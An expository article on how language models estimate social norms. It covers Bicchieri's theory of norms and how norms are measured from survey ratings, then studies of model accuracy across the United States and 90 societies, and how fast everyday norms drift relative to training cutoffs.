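# How language models can track social norms that change or hold only locally

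## What social norms are and what a language model knows of them

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should do, usually backed by approval or disapproval from the group. Norms govern, for example, how long a guest stays and whether a phone belongs on the dinner table. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn a lot about norms from the text developers train them on. But that text ends at a certain date, and hardly any of it describes how people behave in any particular office or group of friends.

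Suppose a company adds an assistant to the chat channel of a seven-person software team. Since a public quarrel two years ago, members have sent criticism of a colleague's work privately, but the team's handbook does not mention this. The assistant reads a draft, finds several mistakes and lists them in the open channel, as programmers do on many public websites. Nobody replies, and over the next week people stop asking it for reviews. Its training contained nothing about this team, and it cannot work out from the silence alone which rule it broke. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading the Room* that people tend to enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which carry little information about the violation. Any response that penalizes a violation, from a reprimand to silence, counts as a sanction.

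### Two expectations and a preference

Social scientists commonly describe a norm as behavior that a group approves or disapproves of and enforces with sanctions. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, by the philosopher Bicchieri (2014), instead defines a norm by the beliefs and preferences that sustain it. People have empirical expectations, meaning that they believe enough of the group follows the rule. They also have normative expectations, meaning that they believe enough of the group thinks members ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Finally, they have a conditional preference, meaning that they prefer to comply provided they hold both expectations. For example, a programmer sends her criticism privately because she sees others on her team do so and thinks they would resent a public correction. On this account, she would lose her reason to comply if she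 stopped holding either belief.

"Enough" is deliberately vague because few norms need everyone to comply, people differ in how many others they want complying before they do the same, and they usually have to guess that number.

A convention needs only the empirical expectation, the belief that others will follow it. Once a traveler expects strangers to bow and not shake hands, she will want to bow too, because her aim is to coordinate with them. A norm typically asks for something the individual would rather not do, and Bicchieri uses game theory to explain why people follow it anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does best by shirking whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both shirk than if they both contribute. Without a norm, the best of the four possible results for a player is to shirk while the partner contributes, and mutual contribution is second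 best. Under a norm of cooperation, sanctions push shirking alone down to third, and mutual contribution becomes the best result. Each player now does best by contributing if the other contributes and by shirking if the other shirks. The group therefore has two stable states, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Which state it is in depends on what its members expect of each other, and those expectations can change quickly.

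Not all philosophers accept this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, for whom a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group personally holds attitudes that support a principle, and a significant proportion knows this. Bicchieri describes how a rule can survive even though most members privately dislike it. Each member sees the others comply, takes their compliance for approval, and keeps quiet, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Her definition counts such a rule as a norm, but the rival definition seems not to, because too few members hold the supporting attitudes. Bicchieri's definition looks more useful for predicting what will happen to a newcomer, since members who dislike the rule still obey it and expect trouble for anyone who doesn't.

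### Habits, convictions and laws

Behavior alone does not show whether a norm exists. The Encyclopedia's entry classes morning toothbrushing as a collective habit rather than a norm, because people would brush whether or not they expected others to. It can look like a norm because nearly everyone does it and many people would think less of a colleague who never did.

Personal moral or religious conviction is harder to tell apart from a social norm, since it can produce the same act for a different reason. In Bicchieri's example, one man may wear a skullcap because his congregation does and would frown at a bare head, while another regards it as part of his compact with God and would wear it alone on an island. The second man's preference is unconditional, so he is not following a social norm. A rough test is whether "nobody else does it" works as an excuse, as it does for unpaid club dues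 but not for an atrocity.

Laws differ from norms in being explicit rules that a state lays down, with stated penalties. A ban on naked sunbathing at a public beach is harder to classify. If bathers stay dressed only because of the fine, what other people do or think doesn't affect their choice, and the Encyclopedia does not call the rule a social norm. Many bathers presumably also expect disapproving looks, in which case a law and a norm cover the same conduct, and either could lapse without the other. Similarly, a contract formally regulates employment, but Bicchieri holds that reputation and informal penalties such as gossip usually have more influence. If she is right, an assistant that has read only the contract will usually be missing the more important influences on the relationship.

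### Measuring a norm by averaging ratings

Researchers cannot observe expectations directly, so they ask people about them. *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (Jackson, 1963) measures a norm by averaging people's approval of different behaviors. In one study of service representatives at a telephone company, respondents used a nine-point scale to rate how much they would approve or disapprove of a representative overstaying her lunch and relief periods, at frequencies from hardly ever to almost always. Jackson plotted the mean rating for each frequency and treated the whole curve as the norm. The peak marks the ideal behavior, and the part above indifference marks the range people will tolerate. Jackson also compared such curves with an organization's written procedures, since people may be strongly committed to a written rule, or hardly at all.

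An appropriateness rating is one person's score for how fitting a behavior is in a situation. Researchers measure the norm by averaging many people's ratings, and they can test a language model by asking it to predict that average.

The average doesn't show whether raters agree, though. If ten people rate public criticism of a colleague on a scale from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate), the mean is 5 whether all ten answer 5 or five answer 1 and five answer 9. The first group is indifferent, while the second is split into two camps, and a newcomer will offend one of them whatever he does. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the indifferent group and 16 in the divided one. Jackson therefore separated intensity, which is how far the curve lies from indifference in either direction, from crystallization,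 which is how closely the raters agree. Jackson took high values of both as adequate evidence that a norm exists, but the two need not rise together. In some of the mental hospitals that Jackson studied, staff felt more strongly about the use of authority where they agreed less.

Bicchieri's definition raises a second difficulty, because a normative expectation is a belief about how other people feel, and Jackson's questionnaire asked how respondents themselves would feel. The Encyclopedia's entry cites a 1972 report on landlords, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Averaging their own attitudes would show complete acceptance, even though their guesses about each other would show a norm still half in force. A survey that asks only one of these questions cannot detect the discrepancy, and a model's predictions of its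 results would not reveal it either, even if they were perfect.

### What training fixes, and when

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The model learns about norms largely as a by-product, from advice columns, forum arguments and novels that depict bad manners. In post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback on answers to turn the network into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes its current models in these terms and lists public internet text, other datasets and text from other models among the training material. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and so does the model's estimate of a norm unless it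 is given later information.

Pretraining and post-training affect a model differently. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, followed OLMo2, a model with openly published training data, through both phases. After pretraining, the model's average answers to prompts asking for the current year fell between 2011 and 2016, although the data ran to December 2023. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. But even before post-training, its choice of verb tense after phrases such as "In 2022 there" implied a present near the true end of the data, so pretraining had already given it an implicit sense of the date that it could not yet state.

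A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A single date can overstate how current the model's knowledge is. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data extended to July 2025 but whose knowledge was most reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models current in October 2026. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, was released that October, so its knowledge was already about four months out of date. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer stated January 2025.

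Most of a model's training text is older than its cutoff, often by many years. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before a cutoff are always thinly covered. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines millions of facts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a cutoff of June 2024. The dates in those facts peak at 2020 and drop steeply around the cutoff. In OLMo2's pretraining data, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year most often named in the phrase "In [year]" was 2008 in one stage and 2010 in the other. An article written in 2023 may discuss 2008, so this count doesn't show when the texts were written.

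More direct evidence comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and checked which version each model predicted best. They call the date of that version the model's effective cutoff. For several models whose data came from one well-defined collection, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For RedPajama, an open model whose developers had included a copy from March 2023, the best match was 2019. They found that new web crawls contain many old pages and that the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies. Cheng and colleagues worry about a user who takes tax advice from a model with outdated tax law. The problem is probably worse for norms, because a page on office etiquette from 2012 may stay online unrevised and undated. *Set the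 Clock* (2024) hypothesizes that pretraining leaves models with a "chaotic sense of time", so that a model may have been trained on the newer fact and still be unable to tell which one to use.

### Newer information and two kinds of gap

There are three ways to bring a trained model up to date. The simplest is to put the information in the prompt, the text the model receives with a request. Models can adapt to information in a prompt or conversation without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The software team's manager could add a line about private criticism to the assistant's instructions, or the assistant could infer the norm from a month of the team's messages. The adaptation lasts only while the text remains in the prompt or conversation.

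Retrieval automates the choice of what text to put in the prompt. A program searches an outside store, such as a company's documents or the web, and adds what it finds. This works only if someone has written the norm down and the search finds the current version.

Retraining changes a model's weights, usually by continuing pretraining on recent text. Cheng and colleagues judged in 2024 that retraining was far too expensive to keep pace with sources that change daily. New material may also overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) is an attempt to update models without it. Even frequent and flawless retraining would not teach a model the software team's practice, which appears in no public text.

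It helps to distinguish two gaps in a model's knowledge of norms. The first arises when a norm has changed since training. The model has plenty of evidence, but all of it predates the change, so the model can be confidently wrong. The obvious remedy is newer text about the same society, which a later model may already have been trained on. The second gap arises when a norm is local to one community, workplace or platform and may never have been in the training text at all. The model then falls back on what people in general consider appropriate. This will often be right, but there is no warning when it isn't. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* makes the broader point that a model's knowledge is thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche", and a small group's norms can be all three.

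Local norms are also hard to document. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation, which people recognize case by case but cannot state as rules. A forum moderator relies on the posted rules and on memory of how the community has dealt with trouble before. People learn both kinds of norm fairly well. A student who joins the faculty, for example, soon learns to behave like faculty. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too fast and vary too much between groups for pretrained knowledge to stay current, so a model needs normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them.

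The gaps can also occur together. If the software team settles its quarrel next spring and goes back to open criticism, the manager's line in the prompt will be out of date too, and the assistant will keep sending private notes after everyone else has stopped.

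## How accurately models estimate the norms of whole societies

A frozen estimate should be most accurate for a large society that people have written about at length, with norms measured before the training cutoff. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this case for the United States. The study paired 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as belching on a bus or flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario's mean rating served as the norm.

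The researchers asked the model to imagine people from the United States rating the scenario on the same scale, and to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give" to up to two decimals, without comment. They gave the model each scenario five times and averaged its answers.

Their main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimate and the human mean across scenarios. They computed it for the model and for every participant. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an error of 0.68 points, lower than any of the 555 participants, and its estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the human means. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's answers, and two participants then had lower errors than the model. Three newer models did nearly as well in a second study in August 2025.

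| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at placing scenarios relative to one another, as measured by correlation with the human means, but its estimates were further from those means on average. A journal version of the US work appeared in 2026 as *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*.

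### Predicting an average and giving a rating

The claim that models outperform humans needs some care, because the participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average. In the divided group of ten people from earlier, five rate public criticism at 1 and five at 9. All ten may know how the group is split, yet each person's rating is 4 points away from the mean of 5, while a model that answers 5 has no error.

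Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be, and only partly their own taste. On that view, every participant was estimating the same thing as the model. This is plausible for fighting in church but less so for cursing in a bar, where people presumably know that others disagree with them. The researchers accept that a fairer test would give people and models the same prediction task.

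Comparing the model with individual people seems to favor the model, because only the model was trying to match the average human rating. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, argues instead that the game is rigged in favor of humans, since the right answers are whatever humans typically say. Because of the model's advantage, its ranking against individuals shows rather little. Its error of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 9 is a firmer result, though some of that error is noise in the human means, which had a median standard error of 0.32. Haggstrom also points out, more convincingly, that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it, and this test measures only the knowledge.

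### Where the American estimates go wrong

A model with a small average error can still be far off on particular behaviors. GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, while participants' mean rating was 7.72. The three newer models came within about a point of the human mean, so only GPT-4.5 made this mistake. All four models misjudged reading in church, which had a human mean of 6.43. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, Claude Sonnet 4 went even lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too low, while GPT-5 guessed too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants thought of hymns and scripture, and that the models' estimates reflect private reading during a service.

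All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. The researchers speculate that fiction shows the couple kissing but leaves out the annoyed people behind them. Mumbling sounds bad in general but is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The largest error they list is Claude Sonnet 4's estimate for reading in class, which was 5.74 points too low.

The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios (their errors correlated at .29 to .60), so asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a second person who grew up somewhere else.

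These results don't show whether models can track changing norms, because both models learned from text written after the survey. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, nine months after the survey. Anthropic gives March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, although *LLMLagBench* lists the company's stated date as January 2025. If American norms changed completely in 2027, GPT-4.5 would still score 0.68 on these ratings, so a test of norm drift needs ratings collected after a model's cutoff.

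### Ninety societies

Strimling and colleagues warned that the models might do worse on societies culturally distant from the United States. Three of the four researchers then tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They took their human ratings from a survey conducted between July 2023 and May 2024 and reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations on a six-point scale coded from −2.5 to +2.5.

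The prompt was almost the same as in the American study, with the name of a society filled in. The researchers began with GPT-5, publicly registered two predictions based on its results, and then tested those predictions on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Within a single society, the models again did well, with average correlations of .83 to .87 between their estimates and the survey means across the 150 scenarios. But a model can do this well by relying on distinctions that presumably hold almost everywhere, such as that singing suits a party better than a funeral. Testing whether it captures cultural differences requires comparing its estimates for the same scenario across societies. Those estimates can get the size of the differences wrong, or the pattern, meaning which societies are stricter and which more permissive. These invented ratings of one scenario in four societies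 show each error alone and then both together.

| | Survey mean | Magnitude wrong | Pattern wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Society B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Society C | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Society D | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Spread relative to survey | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with survey | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

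The spread here is the standard deviation across societies. A traveler relying on a model with only the magnitude error would still learn correctly that D is more permissive than A, but would underestimate the difference. A model with only the pattern error would make B look the most permissive of the four.

The real models made both errors. On average, their estimates varied 43% to 49% as much across societies as the survey means did, and correlated with those means at .23 to .33. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below .30. Sampling noise in the survey accounts for a little of this, since a typical mean was based on about 54 ratings. Correcting for noise raises the relative variation to 47% to 54% and the correlations to .26 to .40.

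The wrong pattern looks like the more serious problem. Someone who can't tell the societies apart does best to give them all the same average, and in the table the estimates with both errors miss the survey by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 1.5 for those with only the pattern wrong. To minimize squared error, a forecaster whose guesses correlate with the truth at .3 should spread them only 30% as widely as the truth. By that standard, the models' estimates already differ too much between societies, and stretching them to full size would make them worse. If one treats GPT-5's average figures as though they described a single scenario, its squared error is only 2% or 3% smaller than it would be if it gave every society the worldwide average.

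The models also compare much less favorably with individuals here. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local mean than 46% of respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. In the society where it did worst, each model beat between 2% and 17% of respondents.

The survey's sampling may explain some of the models' errors, but it seems unlikely to explain most of them. The samples were not nationally representative, and most respondents whose status is known were students. However, Eriksson and colleagues point out that the survey's answers on belief in God, gender equality and personal freedom correlate at .73 to .85 with those from representative surveys. When they asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings, the average correlation rose only from .28 to .30.

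### Kissing, talking and the language of the prompt

Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Ranking the behaviors by accuracy gave much the same order for all four models. The survey had asked why someone might disapprove of a behavior, and the models were more accurate where more people answered that it was vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless. This held after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario.

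They tentatively suggest that this is because people write explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. A guidebook will warn visitors about kissing in public, but few books discuss how acceptable it is to chat on a bus in Ghana compared with Peru. But the pattern is based on only 15 behaviors, so it could have other causes.

Models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies. But these societies tended to have more typical norms, and their ratings differed more from one scenario to the next. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, most of the gap in errors disappeared, and for some models all of it did. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models know more about rich countries.

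Models might also have knowledge from text in other languages that they don't use when prompted in English. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of the local questionnaire. Correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The estimates also spread out more, which closed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread.

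A wider spread in a model's estimates doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of the societies, because changing the prompt's language can shift the estimates whatever society the model is rating. The researchers therefore asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When Claude Opus 4.6 rated each society in its own language, the relative spread of its estimates nearly doubled, from 41% to 80%, but the part of that variation that matched the surveyed differences hardly changed. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra variation matched the survey somewhat better.

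Algeria and Saudi Arabia make the cleanest comparison because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers regressed each model's estimated difference between the two societies on the surveyed difference, so a slope of 1 would mean full recovery and 0 would mean none. The slopes ran from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic, so no model reproduced the surveyed differences between the two societies.

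### What models assume when nobody names a society

Most people who ask an assistant for advice on manners don't mention their country. Eriksson and colleagues imitated this by leaving the society out of the prompt. Three models then gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second by a hundredth of a point.

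The default estimates are not especially accurate for Americans. When the researchers compared them with the surveyed norms of all 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th for closeness of match, depending on the model. The defaults reflect the models' own picture of the United States, which is only loosely related to what Americans told the survey.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found a similar default inside three smaller open-weight models. They compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed that state least in all three. The default also affected the advice the models wrote. When the prompt named no country, their answers matched the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other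 70. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that when prompts named no culture, 33% of answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B fitted the United States best and 27% fitted the United Kingdom best. It reports similar trends in the other models it tested.

Models' default answers are less consistently American on broad values than on everyday manners. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries and found that five models were closest to the United States, but two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, were closest to Iran. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" fell among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of world values.

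### Why the differences come out too small

Eriksson and colleagues offer several explanations for why the models underestimate differences between societies. The models may have little information about particular societies, the prompt may fail to draw out the information they have (a failure of elicitation), or they may convert it into numbers badly (a failure of calibration). The researchers say that more than one explanation may apply and that their data cannot separate them. They do rule out a general tendency to compress estimates, because within a society the models' estimates for the scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents' answers.

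Some evidence from smaller models suggests that they contain cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts fail to draw out. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, a simple classifier used a model's internal state to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from, and it was right far more often than chance. In most of the setups tested, altering the internal state directly also produced more faithful cultural detail than naming the culture in the prompt. Arif and colleagues found that when models were told the country, they picked the locally correct behavior from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but recommended it in only 58% to 75% of free answers. This comparison exaggerates the gap between what models recognize and what they use, because guessing between two options is already right 50% of the time.

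It is doubtful how far any of this carries over to other kinds of norms. Cultural guides cover facts such as whether Indonesian hosts open a gift at once, and a model may have learned thousands of these but nothing about the norms for talking on buses.

Calibration can fail when a prompt doesn't describe its scale in words. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models answer 42 questions from a European survey as residents of 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a range of numbers, the models ranked the countries backwards on some questions. Naming the ends of the scale in words stopped this. This can't explain the 90-society result, because Eriksson and colleagues described both ends of their scale. They also tried a scale from 0 to 100 and a more direct question, and the differences were still too small.

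The form of the task may matter more than the scale. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to play individual respondents with a given age, education, politics or country. The models made the opposite error, exaggerating gaps between groups to two to four times their real size. In real American answers, for example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one model's simulated answers it explained about 67%. Perhaps models give cautious estimates when asked for an average but rely on stereotypes when asked to play a member of a group. This can't be the full explanation, however, because in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* models told to answer as people from a named country still moved too little toward that country's values.

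Missing knowledge is the best explanation for the failure on Algeria and Saudi Arabia, since prompting in either language recovered none of the difference. But two failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The four models in the 90-society test have private weights, so outside researchers can't examine their internals as Arif and colleagues did with theirs.

### Change that had already happened

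The 90-society survey shares 120 scenarios and 26 societies with one from 2000 to 2003, and comparing the two shows that norms changed in between. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate average ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the change implied by those estimates with the measured change. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Always guessing that the norm had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

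Most of the models' limited success came from the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became far more common over the period. Without those scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was near zero or slightly negative for three models and .35 for Gemini. The two surveys questioned different kinds of people, so some of the measured change may not be real. Still, this task was easier than tracking norms that change after training, because the change was already over. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025, more than a year after the later survey closed. Even so, its estimates of which norms had loosened and which had tightened were no better than chance.

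## How far and how fast everyday norms change

The models' failure to recover twenty years of change matters more if norms changed a lot in that time. Norm drift is change over time in what a group expects of its members. It takes several forms, and surveys of appropriateness ratings detect some much better than others.

### Four kinds of drift

The simplest change is a slow rise or fall in the average rating of the same behavior in the same situation, as when slightly fewer people each year mind a colleague wearing headphones. An old estimate is then a little wrong, and the error usually grows each year.

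A shock can change a norm within months. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined surveys of 30,431 people in 43 countries, conducted from April to December 2019 and from March to July 2020. Norms about washing hands became stricter. The researchers had expected the threat to strengthen norms in general, but most others, such as the one against listening to music on headphones at a funeral, showed no robust change. *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* reports significant change on only two of the survey's 13 questions about hygiene norms. People had become much stricter about washing hands after coming home and after shaking hands. A model trained on text from 2019 would have been out of date on those two points and about as accurate as before on the other eleven.

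Sometimes a new situation calls for a norm that did not exist before. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked Americans to rate the appropriateness of behaviors such as taking selfies, working on a laptop and talking on the phone in everyday situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. Analogies with older behaviors predict these ratings with mixed success. Writing averaged 4.91 and working on a laptop 3.81, a difference of about a point. Talking averaged 7.06 but talking on the phone only 4.08, so treating a phone call like any other conversation would overestimate its appropriateness by about 3 points.

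Finally, an expectation can stay the same while the people who enforce it change. Suppose librarians stop hushing noisy visitors and other readers start glaring at them instead. Ratings of loud talk in a library might not change, but a visitor who watches only the librarian would miss the sanction. Good data on this are scarce. Andrighetto and colleagues found that people punished norm-breakers slightly less often early in the pandemic, although most of the norms held, but this doesn't show who was doing the punishing.

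### American manners in 1974 and 2023

The comparison of everyday norms that covers the longest period starts with a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, who had American college students rate 15 behaviors in 15 situations. They took the behaviors from diaries that students kept for a day. In January 2023, Eriksson and colleagues asked about 14 of these behaviors again, in the survey of 555 Americans that was later used to test GPT-4.5. They left out sleeping because it isn't a conscious act.

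Most of the 14 behaviors were rated somewhat lower in 2023, and ratings for fighting and arguing fell the most. To explain the pattern, the researchers also asked how loud, how aggressive and how pleasurable each behavior is, and how much space it takes up. They reversed the scores for loudness, aggression and space, then averaged all four into an index. A high score means that a behavior pleases the person doing it and bothers bystanders little. The index explained 64% of the variance in how much the ratings changed. When the researchers separated its parts, the burden on bystanders predicted the change, and adding pleasure did not improve the prediction.

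On the fitted line, each additional point on the index went with a change 0.55 points more favorable. Fighting scores about 1.5 on the index and reading about 4.5, so the line predicts that fighting lost about 1.6 points relative to reading over 49 years. That is roughly 0.03 points a year on a scale from 0 to 9.

The comparison has two obvious weaknesses. Fourteen behaviors make a small sample, and the 1974 raters were students, while those in 2023 were a broader group of adults. Eriksson and colleagues reply that demographic groups in 2023 agreed almost perfectly on how the behaviors compare, with correlations of .97 to .99 between young and old, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without a degree. This is a good defense of the finding that burdensome behaviors fell most, but a weaker defense of the finding that ratings fell in general, because a correlation doesn't reflect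 the overall level of the ratings. If students rate everything half a point more leniently than other adults, the two groups' ratings will still correlate perfectly, and replacing students with other adults will look like a decline.

### Twenty years of change in 22 societies

The global survey by Eriksson and colleagues can be compared with the survey from 2000 to 2003, over a shorter period but across many more societies. These are the changes in the average ratings of the 12 behaviors included in both surveys, across 22 societies, on the six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

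| Behavior | Mean change | Standard deviation across societies | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 0.21 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 0.23 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 0.19 | 90.9% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 0.34 | 59.1% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 0.36 | 40.9% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 0.19 | 40.9% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 0.31 | 45.5% |
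| Kissing | −0.07 | 0.37 | 36.4% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 0.39 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 0.33 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 0.32 | 18.2% |

Even the largest of these changes is only about a ninth of the scale. In 2023, people disapproved of largely the same behaviors as they had twenty years earlier. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms became more permissive overall, but the estimated shift is just 0.03 points and depends heavily on which behaviors the survey included. If crying and headphones are excluded, the average rating for the other ten behaviors fell by about 0.04 points.

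The difference in the behaviors rated largely explains why the American ratings mostly fell while the global ones rose slightly. The American list includes fighting, shouting and belching, which bother other people. The global list has none of these but includes using headphones and reading newspapers, which mostly don't. The studies look compatible where they overlap. Ratings for arguing fell in both, and the global study also found that norms had tightened for behaviors people call inconsiderate.

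The studies also cover different places and periods. An American norm could have tightened sharply between 1974 and 2000 and loosened a little since, so both results could be right. The change from students to a broader sample may also account for some of the American decline. The available data don't show how much each of these causes contributes to the difference. People seem to have become less tolerant of some behaviors that disturb others and more relaxed about several that don't, so neither "stricter" nor "more permissive" describes the overall change well.

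### How much error drift adds

Headphones are a good test case because few norms on the list changed more. The headphone norm moved 0.48 points over about twenty years, or 0.024 points a year. At that rate, if a model's estimate was exactly right when its training data ended two years ago, it would now be off by about 0.05 points.

Eriksson and colleagues report that the models in the 90-society test already had average errors within a society of 0.68 to 0.93 points on the same scale. Two years of drift in the headphone norm equals 5% to 7% of these errors. At that rate, drift would take about 28 years to equal the smallest of them.

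Drift can also increase or reduce the error a model already has. The four models rated scenarios 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable, on average, than respondents did. If a model is too strict about both headphones and arguing, its error on headphones grows as that norm loosens, while its error on arguing shrinks as people come to dislike arguing more.

The two-year figure may understate the error, since much of a model's training text is far older than its cutoff. If the estimate reflects attitudes from ten years ago, the headphones error is 0.24 points, still well below the models' usual error. The calculation also assumes that the norm changed at a steady rate, which two surveys cannot establish. If the whole shift happened within five years, the norm moved by about 0.1 points a year during that time, and a two-year-old estimate would have been off by 0.2 points.

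Under each of these assumptions, drift is not the main problem for slow-changing norms that a whole society shares. A developer would improve a model's estimates of these norms more by correcting its errors about the present than by retraining it every few months to keep up with change.

### What the averages hide

Each figure in the table averages ten situations, so a large change in one situation can have little effect on the figure. If cursing had become 0.9 points more acceptable at parties and nowhere else, the table would show the same +0.09. Norms can change this selectively. During the pandemic, attitudes to washing hands after a handshake changed sharply, while most hygiene norms did not.

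Averaging across societies has a similar effect. Bargaining shows no change on average, but the standard deviation of 0.36 means that societies typically moved about a third of a point in one direction or the other. Some of this movement must be noise, but the zero average is not evidence that the norm stayed the same in any particular country.

A national average can also hide changes within small groups. If 5% of a population went from rating a behavior extremely inappropriate to rating it extremely appropriate, the national mean would rise by 0.25 points, about as much as ten years of headphone drift, but for members of that group the norm would have reversed. An assistant that works for them would need to know this, and even a very accurate estimate of the national mean would not show it.

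Opinions on contested moral issues can also change faster than everyday manners. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) estimates change on 33 issues in 94 societies from surveys that began in the 1980s. The ratio of people who consider homosexuality justifiable to those who don't grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in an evenly divided society would rise to 53% after two years and 66% after ten.

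### The moral argument theory

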